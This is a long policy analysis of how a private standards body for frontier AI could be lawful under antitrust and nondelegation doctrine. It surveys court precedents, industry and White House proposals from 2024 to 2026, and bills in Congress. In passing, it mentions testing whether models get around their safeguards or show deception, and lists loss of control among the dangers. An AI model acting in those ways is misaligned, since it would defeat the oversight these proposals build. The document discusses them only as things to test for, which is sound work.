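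By the same reasoning, AI companies could probably agree to report their models' test results honestly. A rule against publishing a model's weights for anyone to download would be harder to defend, because it would outlaw the way some of the leading companies' cheapest rivals do business. The companies would need good evidence that the danger justified the rule.

The second case, *Wilk v. AMA*, concerned a boycott of chiropractors. The code barred doctors from associating professionally with anyone whose methods lacked a scientific basis, and the AMA called chiropractic an "unscientific cult". Doctors who followed the code could not refer patients to chiropractors or share a practice with them. Chester Wilk and other chiropractors sued in 1976. A jury sided with the AMA, but an appeals court ordered a new trial, and in 1987 a federal judge ruled the boycott illegal. The appeals court upheld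 that ruling in 1990.

In *Wilk*, the courts let the AMA argue in its defense that it was protecting patients. The judge accepted that the AMA was genuinely worried about unscientific treatment, but found that it had not shown that its worry was reasonable throughout the boycott, or that a milder measure, such as informing the public, would have failed. An AI standards body that considered a developer reckless could therefore publish its evidence. If it told its members to stop selling that developer computing power, it would have to explain why a public warning was not enough.

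### Slowing down together

Some people who fear advanced AI want the leading companies to agree to develop it more slowly. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, thinks such a private agreement is unlikely to work. He calls it "naked", meaning that it restrains competition without being part of some useful joint activity. He expects competitors to choose whatever pace maximises their profits, which would almost certainly mean much less innovation than is best for the public.

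Hovenkamp's point about who chooses still matters for people who want a slowdown and may welcome less innovation. Companies could agree to cut the research that costs them most and keep releasing the products that worry the public most.

On such agreements, he cites a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting to the agreement. The comparison is imperfect because they allegedly delayed a safety improvement, whereas an AI slowdown would delay a possible danger.

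A 1978 Supreme Court decision, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, is a more serious obstacle. The society forbade engineers to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, and only Congress can make exceptions. Supporters of a slowdown pact argue much the same thing, that competition leads companies to release models before they are safe.

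Hovenkamp allows that a sufficiently powerful threat might overcome the courts' hostility. The patient-care defence in *Wilk* gives that view some support, but it came from an appeals court and the AMA still lost, so a company's lawyers would take a large risk by relying on it. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue over a plan, but a state or a competitor could still sue.

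### Setting conditions for release

Hovenkamp prefers a properly designed standards organisation. About 600 private standards organisations operate in the United States, and courts have usually tolerated them. Under the rule of reason, a challenger must prove that the organisation has market power and that its standard actually limits competition on price or quality. An organisation that covers a whole industry will usually have market power, so most cases depend on how it used that power.

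In the leading case, *Eliason*, a manufacturer of refrigerator parts challenged the National Sanitation Foundation's refusal to approve its product. The court upheld the refusal. To win, a challenger had to show that the foundation had either treated it worse than its competitors or acted in a plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable way. The foundation's requirements were objective, manufacturers could read them before selling a product, and states could use them in their own safety rules.

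According to Hovenkamp, members of a standards organisation may also agree not to use a product that the organisation has found unsafe. AI companies could therefore probably agree not to release any model that fails a published safety test, such as one that checks whether it helps people make biological weapons. An agreement that nobody would train a larger model for a year would be much harder to defend under antitrust law, because it would apply whether or not a particular model was dangerous.

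The Supreme Court case *Allied Tube* (1988) shows how members can misuse a standards body. Makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of a model building code, so they recruited about 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic pipe lost 394 to 390. The association later reversed its decision under threat of antitrust action. NERC votes by segment, which would have made this tactic much less effective because extra voters in a segment don't increase its weight.

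In *Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers with ties to one manufacturer used an engineering society's letterhead to suggest that a competitor's boiler safety device was dangerous. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. A standards body for AI would therefore have to supervise any company employees who interpreted its standards.

In 2004, Congress limited the damages a standards body can owe to the actual losses it causes, instead of three times as much, if it uses open and balanced procedures and notifies the government of its work. The companies that take part do not get this protection. If Cohere could show that its larger competitors had written a test to keep it out of the market, it could still sue them for triple damages.

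Lawyers also disagree about whether AI needs standards set in advance. According to Hovenkamp, Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, believes that the courts, the FTC and existing law can deal with dangerous AI products. He answers that if penalties after the fact were enough, the United States would hardly have so many bodies setting safety standards for buildings, electrical goods and medical devices.

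### When supervision protects a body from antitrust law

Antitrust law generally does not apply to restraints on competition that a state imposes as a matter of policy. In 2015, in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*, the Supreme Court decided when a licensing board run by members of the profession it licenses can claim this immunity. Six of the North Carolina board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When beauty salons and mall kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering them and others to stop. State law did not specify whether whitening teeth counted as dentistry.

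The court ruled 6–3 against the board. A state board controlled by people who compete in a market is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, not just the procedure, must be able to veto or change it, and may not compete in the market. A power to intervene that nobody uses is not enough. The three dissenting judges thought the board was immune simply because the state had made it a government agency.

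This ruling covers boards created by states. For a body under federal supervision, courts ask whether Congress meant the regulatory statute to displace antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix brokers' commissions, because the SEC had authority over the rates and had been using it. An AI statute could avoid such disputes by stating an exemption and its limits. A purely voluntary body would have no such exemption, even if the White House praised it.

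### Government power in private hands

A statute that solves the antitrust problem raises a constitutional one. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the President, so neither Congress nor a federal agency may give either power to a private body, a rule known as the private nondelegation doctrine. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in 1936 when it struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set working hours for the whole industry. In 1940 it upheld a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

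In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) use of a private company to help run a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. The company calculated figures that the FCC used to set telecoms companies' contributions. The FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could revise its figures before they had any effect.

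Most private regulators have more discretion than this. They make policy when they write safety rules, and they do the work of police and prosecutors when they inspect and fine companies. Recent lawsuits over horse racing have tested how much of this work Congress can assign to a private body.

### The horse-racing authority

Congress passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act in 2020 after a series of scandals. The Act replaced differing state rules on doping and racetrack safety with national ones, and put a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of writing and enforcing them. Five of the Authority's nine directors come from outside the industry. Congress copied much of the design from the law on stockbrokers, with the FTC as overseer instead of the SEC.

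Congress required the FTC to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the statute, even if the FTC thought the rule unwise. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them that it could not question the Authority's choice. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the law unconstitutional because the FTC had too little power over the private body it was supposed to supervise.

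Congress fixed this defect within weeks by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, using wording from the law on stockbrokers. The Authority still writes the first draft of each rule, but all three appeals courts that have considered the amended law have accepted this arrangement, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

The horsemen's associations then challenged the Authority's enforcement powers. The Fifth Circuit struck those powers down in 2024, but the Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld them. SCOTUSblog's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association* (2024) records that the Supreme Court kept the law in force that October. In 2025 the Court told the lower courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Sixth Circuit upheld the powers again, and Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit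 Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) quotes its chief judge, Jeffrey Sutton, as writing that the Authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement". The Fifth Circuit struck the powers down again on 11 June 2026, and the Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by July 2026.

In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026), the Fifth Circuit reasoned that the FTC can review a penalty from scratch, but only after the Authority and its contractor have investigated, searched, charged and punished someone. A penalty normally takes effect at once unless the FTC or its judge suspends it, and if the accused settles, the FTC may never examine the case. Judge Duncan compared this to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and fine speeding drivers while the mayor hears appeals, where most people would say the enthusiasts were enforcing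 the law.

One of the court's examples concerns a veterinarian who left two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer, where the Authority's investigators found them two weeks after the ban took effect. He received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban from practice, though the Authority accepted that he had bought the substance long before it was banned and forgotten about it. An FTC judge upheld the penalty, and the commissioners declined to review it. The penalty looks harsh, but the case is mixed evidence for the court's argument because a government judge did review the decision and agreed with it.

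The Authority argued that its powers were no greater than FINRA's. Duncan answered with a comparison of the two supervising agencies.

| Power | SEC over FINRA | FTC over the racing authority |
|---|---|---|
| Change the private body's rules | Yes | Yes, since the amendment |
| Investigate violations itself | Yes | No |
| Sue violators for an injunction | Yes, and FINRA cannot | No, only the Authority can |
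| Remove directors | Yes, for cause | No |
| Withdraw the body's powers | Yes | No |

Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) defend the racing law for the federal government in *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, arguing that the FTC controls enforcement by approving the rules for investigations and reviewing penalties. In their example, a jockey whips a horse too often. The Authority could decide the case from a video of the race, but the FTC could then watch the same video and decide for itself, so the Authority's decision would in practice be only a recommendation. They add that the Authority has never issued a subpoena or sought an injunction, and that since December 2025 an FTC rule has required it to get the agency's approval before doing either.

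Part of the dispute is procedural, because the horsemen challenged the law as a whole and so had to show that it could never operate constitutionally. The government says the whipping example defeats that claim, and the Sixth Circuit preferred to wait for disputes about particular investigations. The Fifth Circuit replied that the problem is who holds the power, however carefully they use it. It also held that the FTC cannot reassign by rule a power that Congress gave to the Authority. By that reasoning, only Congress can fix the law, so the December 2025 rule is not enough.

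In August 2026 the government and the Authority each asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. The Fifth Circuit has suspended its ruling, so the law remains in force in most of the country. FBT Gibbons reports that litigation has stopped enforcement of the law in some places, including Louisiana and West Virginia.

The Authority has also faced a legal challenge over how it divides its costs. It first divided them partly by the prize money at each track, a formula that fell heavily on the richest races. Churchill Downs, the company that stages the Kentucky Derby, objected to a bill of roughly $2 million, and in April 2026 a federal judge found the formula arbitrary. The Authority now charges by the number of horses that start. An AI body that divided its costs by revenue or computing power could expect similar lawsuits and would need to give reasons for its formula.

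### Expulsion before review

The SEC supervises FINRA more closely, but FINRA's powers have still been challenged in court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, decided in November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington considered FINRA's power to expel a member. FINRA had accused Alpine, a Utah brokerage, of repeatedly breaking an order about its treatment of customers, and had begun a fast-track proceeding to expel it. The expulsion would have taken effect immediately, and although Alpine could have appealed to the SEC, it would probably have gone out of business before the SEC ruled.

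The court held that Alpine was likely to win its argument under the private nondelegation doctrine. FINRA could continue the proceeding, but it could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had passed. The ruling was preliminary and did not cover fines or ordinary investigations. The court also did not decide Alpine's broader claim that FINRA's officials should be government appointees. One of the three judges, Justin Walker, would have stopped the proceeding altogether. In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

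A ban on release could be almost as damaging as expulsion to a company that depends on its next model. If a private body could impose a ban immediately, and an agency heard the appeal only months later, the company would have a strong argument under *Alpine*.

### Whether a FINRA for AI would survive

In the abstract of his 2026 paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas makes a serious case for delegation (Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). Besides the usual points about expertise and speed, he argues that government institutions are badly suited to the large investments that safety research needs, and that other countries may accept an independent body's tests more readily than the US government's. But he thinks this case is incomplete, because advocates of "audited self-regulation" may not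 fully acknowledge its past failures and the constitutional barriers to it.

The arguments for delegation conflict with the conditions for making it lawful. If the agency knows too little to judge a model, its right to overrule the private body has little practical effect, as CMS found when it had no data to replace the AMA's. Courts have mostly looked at an agency's legal powers rather than its competence, so an agency without expertise might satisfy the Constitution while supervising very little. Greater agency control will also make the body seem less independent to other countries.

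Legal scholars also disagree about which part of the Constitution is at stake. Alexander Volokh, whose brief in the racing litigation appears on The Volokh Conspiracy, calls the Authority "an unaccountable agency". But he also wrote *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, and he thinks courts should rely on other rules rather than that doctrine, such as those on due process and the appointment of federal officers. The choice affects how Congress should design a body. More agency review would answer a nondelegation claim, but answering an appointments claim might require the President or an agency head to choose the directors.

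The Fifth Circuit rejected the appointments claim against the racing authority because the authority's founders had incorporated it privately and the government did not choose its directors. If Congress created an AI body and gave the government permanent power to appoint most of its board, courts would probably treat the body as part of the government. It could still operate, as the board that oversees company auditors does, but its directors would have to be appointed under the Constitution's rules for federal officers.

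A cautious drafter would design the body to satisfy the stricter courts. No rule would take effect until the agency approved it, and the agency could reject or change a rule because it disagreed with the policy. FERC's power to reject a NERC standard and order a new one is probably close enough to satisfy those courts, though FERC cannot write the standard itself. FINRA's fast track, which puts minor changes into force before the SEC reviews them, would be riskier to copy while these cases continue. The body's directors would have no financial interest in the companies it regulates, a safeguard that helped the racing authority defeat a separate due process claim.

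The agency would approve the private body's subpoenas and lawsuits, be able to investigate on its own, and review serious penalties before they took effect. Congress would need to put these powers in the statute, since the Fifth Circuit would not let the FTC add them by rule. If the penalty were a ban on releasing a dangerous model, the company could release the model while the agency was still reviewing the ban. Congress could address this by letting the agency order a short delay in the release on the private body's advice. A government official would then make the urgent decision, and the agency would need staff who could understand the test results within days.

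## The proposals for an AI standards body, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 a policy analyst wrote a short article about an industry-run standards body for AI. By September 2026 the three leading American developers were working on one, but they had reportedly given up on having a public agency supervise it. Meanwhile, members of Congress were drafting bills that would give the main powers to the government.

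### Copying NERC, then FINRA

Christopher Covino argued for copying NERC in a 2024 article for CEPA. A Senate plan released that May had encouraged rules for businesses that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, but not for the companies that develop it. Covino compared this to regulating drivers and ignoring carmakers. Under his proposal, the developers' own body would write and enforce safety and security standards, and a technically competent agency would approve the standards and could request new ones. The body could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, through which leading developers already cooperate on safety.

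Covino's argument was largely about what Congress might pass. California's SB 1047 originally proposed a new state division to write and enforce rules for AI developers, but it was heavily amended after the industry opposed it. Republicans had also sponsored a bill for a private body to set cybersecurity standards for water utilities, and the water industry supported it. Covino admitted that technology giants have far more influence over legislators than small water utilities do. He also admitted that developers would prefer no regulation, but thought they might eventually accept self-regulation as the lesser evil. He expected safety advocates to worry about capture and lax standards, and advised them to lobby for strong oversight and a role for civil society. He did not discuss how the body would be funded.

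Thomas proposed a fuller design in April 2026, based on FINRA. He wanted rules that would bind all competing companies, because a company that spends more on safety than its rivals releases its models later and may lose customers and investors. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and OpenAI had cut the time it spent testing models before release.

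Congress would create a new supervising agency, which would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's self-regulatory body. Congress would also require every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending to join it. Members would fund the body through fees and hold one board seat each. The board would also include independent directors, whose appointment the agency would have to approve. If the body had a dozen members, as Thomas expects, it would need at least 13 independent directors to have the independent majority that the SEC requires at FINRA.

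Thomas gives an example of how a rule might work. If a model scored above a set level on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer would have to submit the results of further tests before releasing it. If the developer released it anyway, the body could suspend the model and fine the company. If the body did nothing, the agency could sue, provided Congress had given it that power.

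Like Covino, Thomas argued that his plan could pass, because a self-regulatory organisation would offer something to both companies and safety advocates. Companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws but needed safety advocates' support. Safety advocates wanted enforceable rules, which they could not get if the industry blocked every bill. By December the bargain looked less likely, because the leading bills in Congress no longer overrode stronger state laws.

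### The companies' plans

In June 2026 the government gave developers a strong reason to want an established regulator. The Trump administration used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks without established rules or procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, and released it more widely in July.

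Around the same time, the heads of the three leading developers each published a plan for regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted an agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum led by the United States, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets to encourage compliance. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body like FINRA. Axios noted that all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, but disagreed over whether the government alone should have the final say. By August, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had each also published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a rival plan from the advocacy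 group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

Under the plan that Hassabis published on 14 July, a model would count as "frontier-class" if it crossed certain thresholds on a set of tests that the standards body would keep up to date. Its developer would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could apparently allow much less time, whereas Thomas suggested that the rules could set a minimum testing period. Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the assessments had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, wherever it was developed and whether or not people could download it.

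The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test whether a model had dangerous skills in hacking or biology, tried to get around its safeguards or showed signs of deception. At first it would develop the tests in consultation with the developers, but later it would write its own and keep them secret so that companies could not tailor their models to them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, though this would carry a serious antitrust risk unless a statute permitted it.

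Hassabis told Axios that most board members should be independent experts, such as winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026. He did not explain who would decide that the voluntary tests had proved effective, who would punish a company that ignored the body or who would hear an appeal. He may have had FINRA's arrangements in mind, since he named it as his model, but those depend on powers that Congress gave to FINRA and the SEC.

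Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". Their approval suggests that the largest developers would cooperate with such a body, but it is weaker evidence about whether the body would be strict with them.

### The White House plan that stalled

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The report, republished as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), relied on anonymous sources, who described an independent regulator that would report to the SEC and let AI companies and Wall Street firms help set safety standards. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, and developers wanted more predictable treatment than they had received in June.

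The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. The report left several of the seven questions open, including who would pay, what the regulator would test and how the SEC would supervise it. David Sacks, an informal adviser to Trump, was already complaining that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. The Chinese developer Moonshot had just released a model that rivalled more expensive American ones.

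Three former officials and policy researchers, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, examined the idea a few days later in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They thought a body like FINRA could be reasonable, but identified problems that FINRA has never faced. A body that tested every leading developer's unreleased models would be a prime target for foreign spies, and some of its findings might themselves be national security secrets. Allied governments might not accept an American body paid for by American companies as the judge of international standards. There is also no settled science of assessing frontier models, and a certificate becomes less useful when the system changes after the test.

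They objected mainly to the funding. They compared industry-funded evaluation to companies paying for their own credit ratings, a practice that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They proposed that only non-industry money should pay for deciding what counts as "safe" and "tested", while the companies paid for shared testing equipment and software. Hassabis had argued for industry money on the grounds that expert staff and large-scale computing are expensive. Splitting the costs would partly answer this, because testing needs far more computing than writing standards does, but non-industry money would still have to cover competitive salaries for the people who write the standards.

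The administration drafted an executive order. According to a September report by The Information (summarized in Chinese in 李 (Li Jia), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more. If that is accurate, the government invited the industry to go first, and the three companies did not simply choose to abandon public oversight.

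### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The three companies had been discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on one. All the known details of its design come from The Information's anonymous sources, who said that it was tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and that the companies planned it without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

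The body would reportedly support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and spell out how developers should carry out their existing promises. The working group had not decided whether the body should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members thought it lacked the resources to keep up with frontier models.

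The group was also considering candidates for the senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, founder of the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI and a board member of OpenAI's foundation. Some of these people had not been formally approached.

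The table compares the main proposals for a private body on the seven questions.

| Question | Covino, 2024 | Thomas, April 2026 | Hassabis, July 2026 | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The developers' body | A board of members and independent directors | A board with an independent majority | The companies' new body |
| Who approves them? | A public agency | A public agency, which would review minor changes afterwards | Unspecified, though with federal oversight | No public agency |
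| Who pays? | Unspecified | Members, through fees | Mostly the industry | Not reported |
| Who must obey? | AI developers | Every company above set thresholds | Volunteers at first, then anyone deploying a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
| Who inspects? | The developers' body | The body or outside auditors | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Outside testers and auditors, and perhaps the body |
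| Who punishes? | The developers' body | The body, and possibly the agency | Unspecified | Not reported |
| Who can overrule it? | The agency | The agency | Unspecified | No public agency |

At the end of September six companies signed a separate agreement with the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, including two whose leaders had resisted new rules. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough authority, bring in outside auditors and have an independent committee of the board review progress. Duball reported that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Zuckerberg called it "a start".

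In October 2026 Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. One of its leaders is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who supervised FINRA when he chaired the SEC. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Its 120 days would run out in February 2027.

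On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for the four goals of their agreement. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the agreement a "nonbinding accord". The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The deadlines make the promises easier to check, but the companies will choose their own auditors, just as hospitals choose their own accreditors.

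### Who should have the final say

ARI and its allies object to companies writing the rules at all. On 16 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed its plans, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked Congress to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. They cited whistleblowers' accounts and that summer's incidents with AI agents as evidence that the companies could not be trusted to write rules for public safety.

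ARI's own blueprint, from August, describes how this might work. It would cover developers that had trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety plan covering five dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- hacking
- automated AI research
- large-scale manipulation
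- loss of control over a model

A federal regulator would set the minimum that each plan had to meet. It could change the technical requirements as safety research advanced, but could never reduce the required margin of safety. ARI would let companies contribute evidence and advice, but not write the requirements.

Government examiners would check all the developers at first. If a good market in private auditing developed, each developer would face two examinations for each danger, one by the government and one by an accredited auditor of the developer's choice. In the final phase, the regulator would choose a second private auditor to replace most of the government examinations. The government would always do some examinations itself to compare its findings with the auditors', much as CMS has done with hospital accreditors. Only the government could impose penalties. In an emergency, senior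 officials could halt a model's development or use at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

Supporters of a self-regulatory organisation repeat their arguments about expertise and pay. Thomas adds that outsiders cannot see many of the details that matter. ARI suggests using a national laboratory's special hiring and pay powers. It thinks the government can develop the expertise but may not have enough staff to examine every developer continuously, so its proposal allows for private auditors later.

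The ARI and Thomas proposals are more alike than their language suggests, because Thomas would give the supervising agency the final say over rules and penalties, partly to satisfy the Constitution. They differ over who first drafts the rules and whether a private body may impose penalties. The Standards Authority proposal differs more from both, because the body would reportedly have no supervising agency.

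Steele, who would give a self-regulatory organisation only a narrow role, worries that hurried policymakers could lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also rejects relying on the companies alone, and in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* he wants some way to ensure that developers' decisions serve the public interest. Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg made similar criticisms in the week before The Information's report, according to Stan. Hassabis first proposed a body under federal oversight, so none of these criticisms is an objection to that proposal.

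Anthropic's position is less clear. Amodei asked for an agency that could block releases, and the company worked on the Standards Authority. On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the main bill in the House and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Hashim is a critic, and a company may circulate a modest bill because it thinks a strong one would fail. But if his reading of the draft is right, Anthropic was asking lawmakers for less than Amodei had asked for in public.

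### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, the Cohere chief executive who made the "cartel" charge, agrees that AI needs rules. He wrote in a 13 September blog post, quoted by The Straits Times, that the dispute was about who drafts the rules, who has a say and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

Hassabis's essay, written two months earlier, addresses part of this charge. The board would include representatives of open-source developers, who let others download and change their models. Any organisation could become a "Frontier Lab" by building a good enough model, and start-up and university models below the threshold would be exempt. Hassabis told Axios that the "Frontier Lab" label would carry prestige.

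The exemption spares small developers the cost of testing, but a company whose models improved enough to reach the threshold would have to meet standards that its larger competitors had shaped without it. The body would also choose the tests that define the threshold. According to Li, the first round of assessments under the September plan would probably not cover Meta or many open-source developers. Some people in the industry feared that the body would create a new barrier to entry and leave these developers out of writing the standards. The companies had not settled who could join, so it is too early to tell whether these fears are justified.

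Li also reports a different doubt from someone who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up a new organisation, and that this does not necessarily solve the problem. The three companies already belong to the Forum, so they would need to explain what the new body could make them do that the Forum cannot.

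### Meta, Nvidia and competition with China

Huang objects to the alarm behind the proposals. In September he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible" and said they were "not grounded on science". Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train their models, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales, but that does not make him wrong about the evidence. Hassabis agrees that nobody knows what will happen and that experts disagree, but he concludes that people should proceed carefully when they are so uncertain and the stakes are so high.

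Sacks's complaint about government approvals is more practical. Chinese companies may catch up if only American companies have to wait for permission. Hassabis answers that the rules would cover foreign models too, so a Chinese developer would have to pass the same tests to enter the American market. This would treat competitors equally within the United States, but it would not slow a Chinese company that released its models elsewhere, and it would be difficult to enforce against a model that anyone can download. Hassabis hopes that other countries would eventually adopt shared standards. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, but they are still far from agreeing on a test.

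By the end of September, Huang had joined the other executives at the White House, where he said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". He had agreed to voluntary promises, which Nvidia can support without accepting a regulator.

### An insurer owned by the developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist (2026), suggests a mutual insurer, meaning one owned by the AI companies it covers. It would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. An accident at one company would cost the others money, so each would have a reason to object to a careless member. American nuclear operators already own an insurer that gives them a similar reason to cooperate with INPO.

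Dattani and his co-authors think lawsuits alone are inadequate. Courts are slow, judges lack the expertise, and lawyers settle most cases without experts investigating what went wrong.

Thomas had criticised insurance schemes a few months earlier. He pointed out that all the private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, while a single airliner may carry $750 million to $2 billion of cover. Insurers cannot realistically pay for the worst disasters, so a developer would still not bear the full cost of causing one. He also noted that cybersecurity insurers struggled for decades to reduce their customers' risks, and eventually made progress mostly by requiring basic precautions such as prompt software updates. His criticism is strongest for catastrophes, but an insurer that could never pay for one might still penalise the smaller failures that come first, such as an agent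 breaking into another company's systems, provided members could not vote to relax its conditions.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have been more interested in independent auditors than in a self-regulatory organisation. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

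On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Scott Franklin, Trahan and other cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that a developer's duties would depend on its size and could include independent audits, incident reports and risk management plans. The sponsors wanted uniform national standards so that rules would not vary by state. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

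Thomas had already argued that whoever supervises licensed auditors has to know whether their results are valid, and may have to repeat many of their tests to find out. He suggested that a self-regulatory organisation could instead do the audits itself or write rules about procedure that are easier to check. ARI accepts that some tests would be repeated, because it thinks the government needs the practice. It also warns that relying on auditors from the start is risky because no healthy market in AI auditing exists yet.

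By early December, Congress had three main proposals before it, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a new regulator within the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
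| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models | Government must approve each advanced model first | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

The revised FRONTIER Act leaves developers the most freedom, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's improvised reviews into law. Only the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, or require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable when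 their models harm others through actions nobody intended. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

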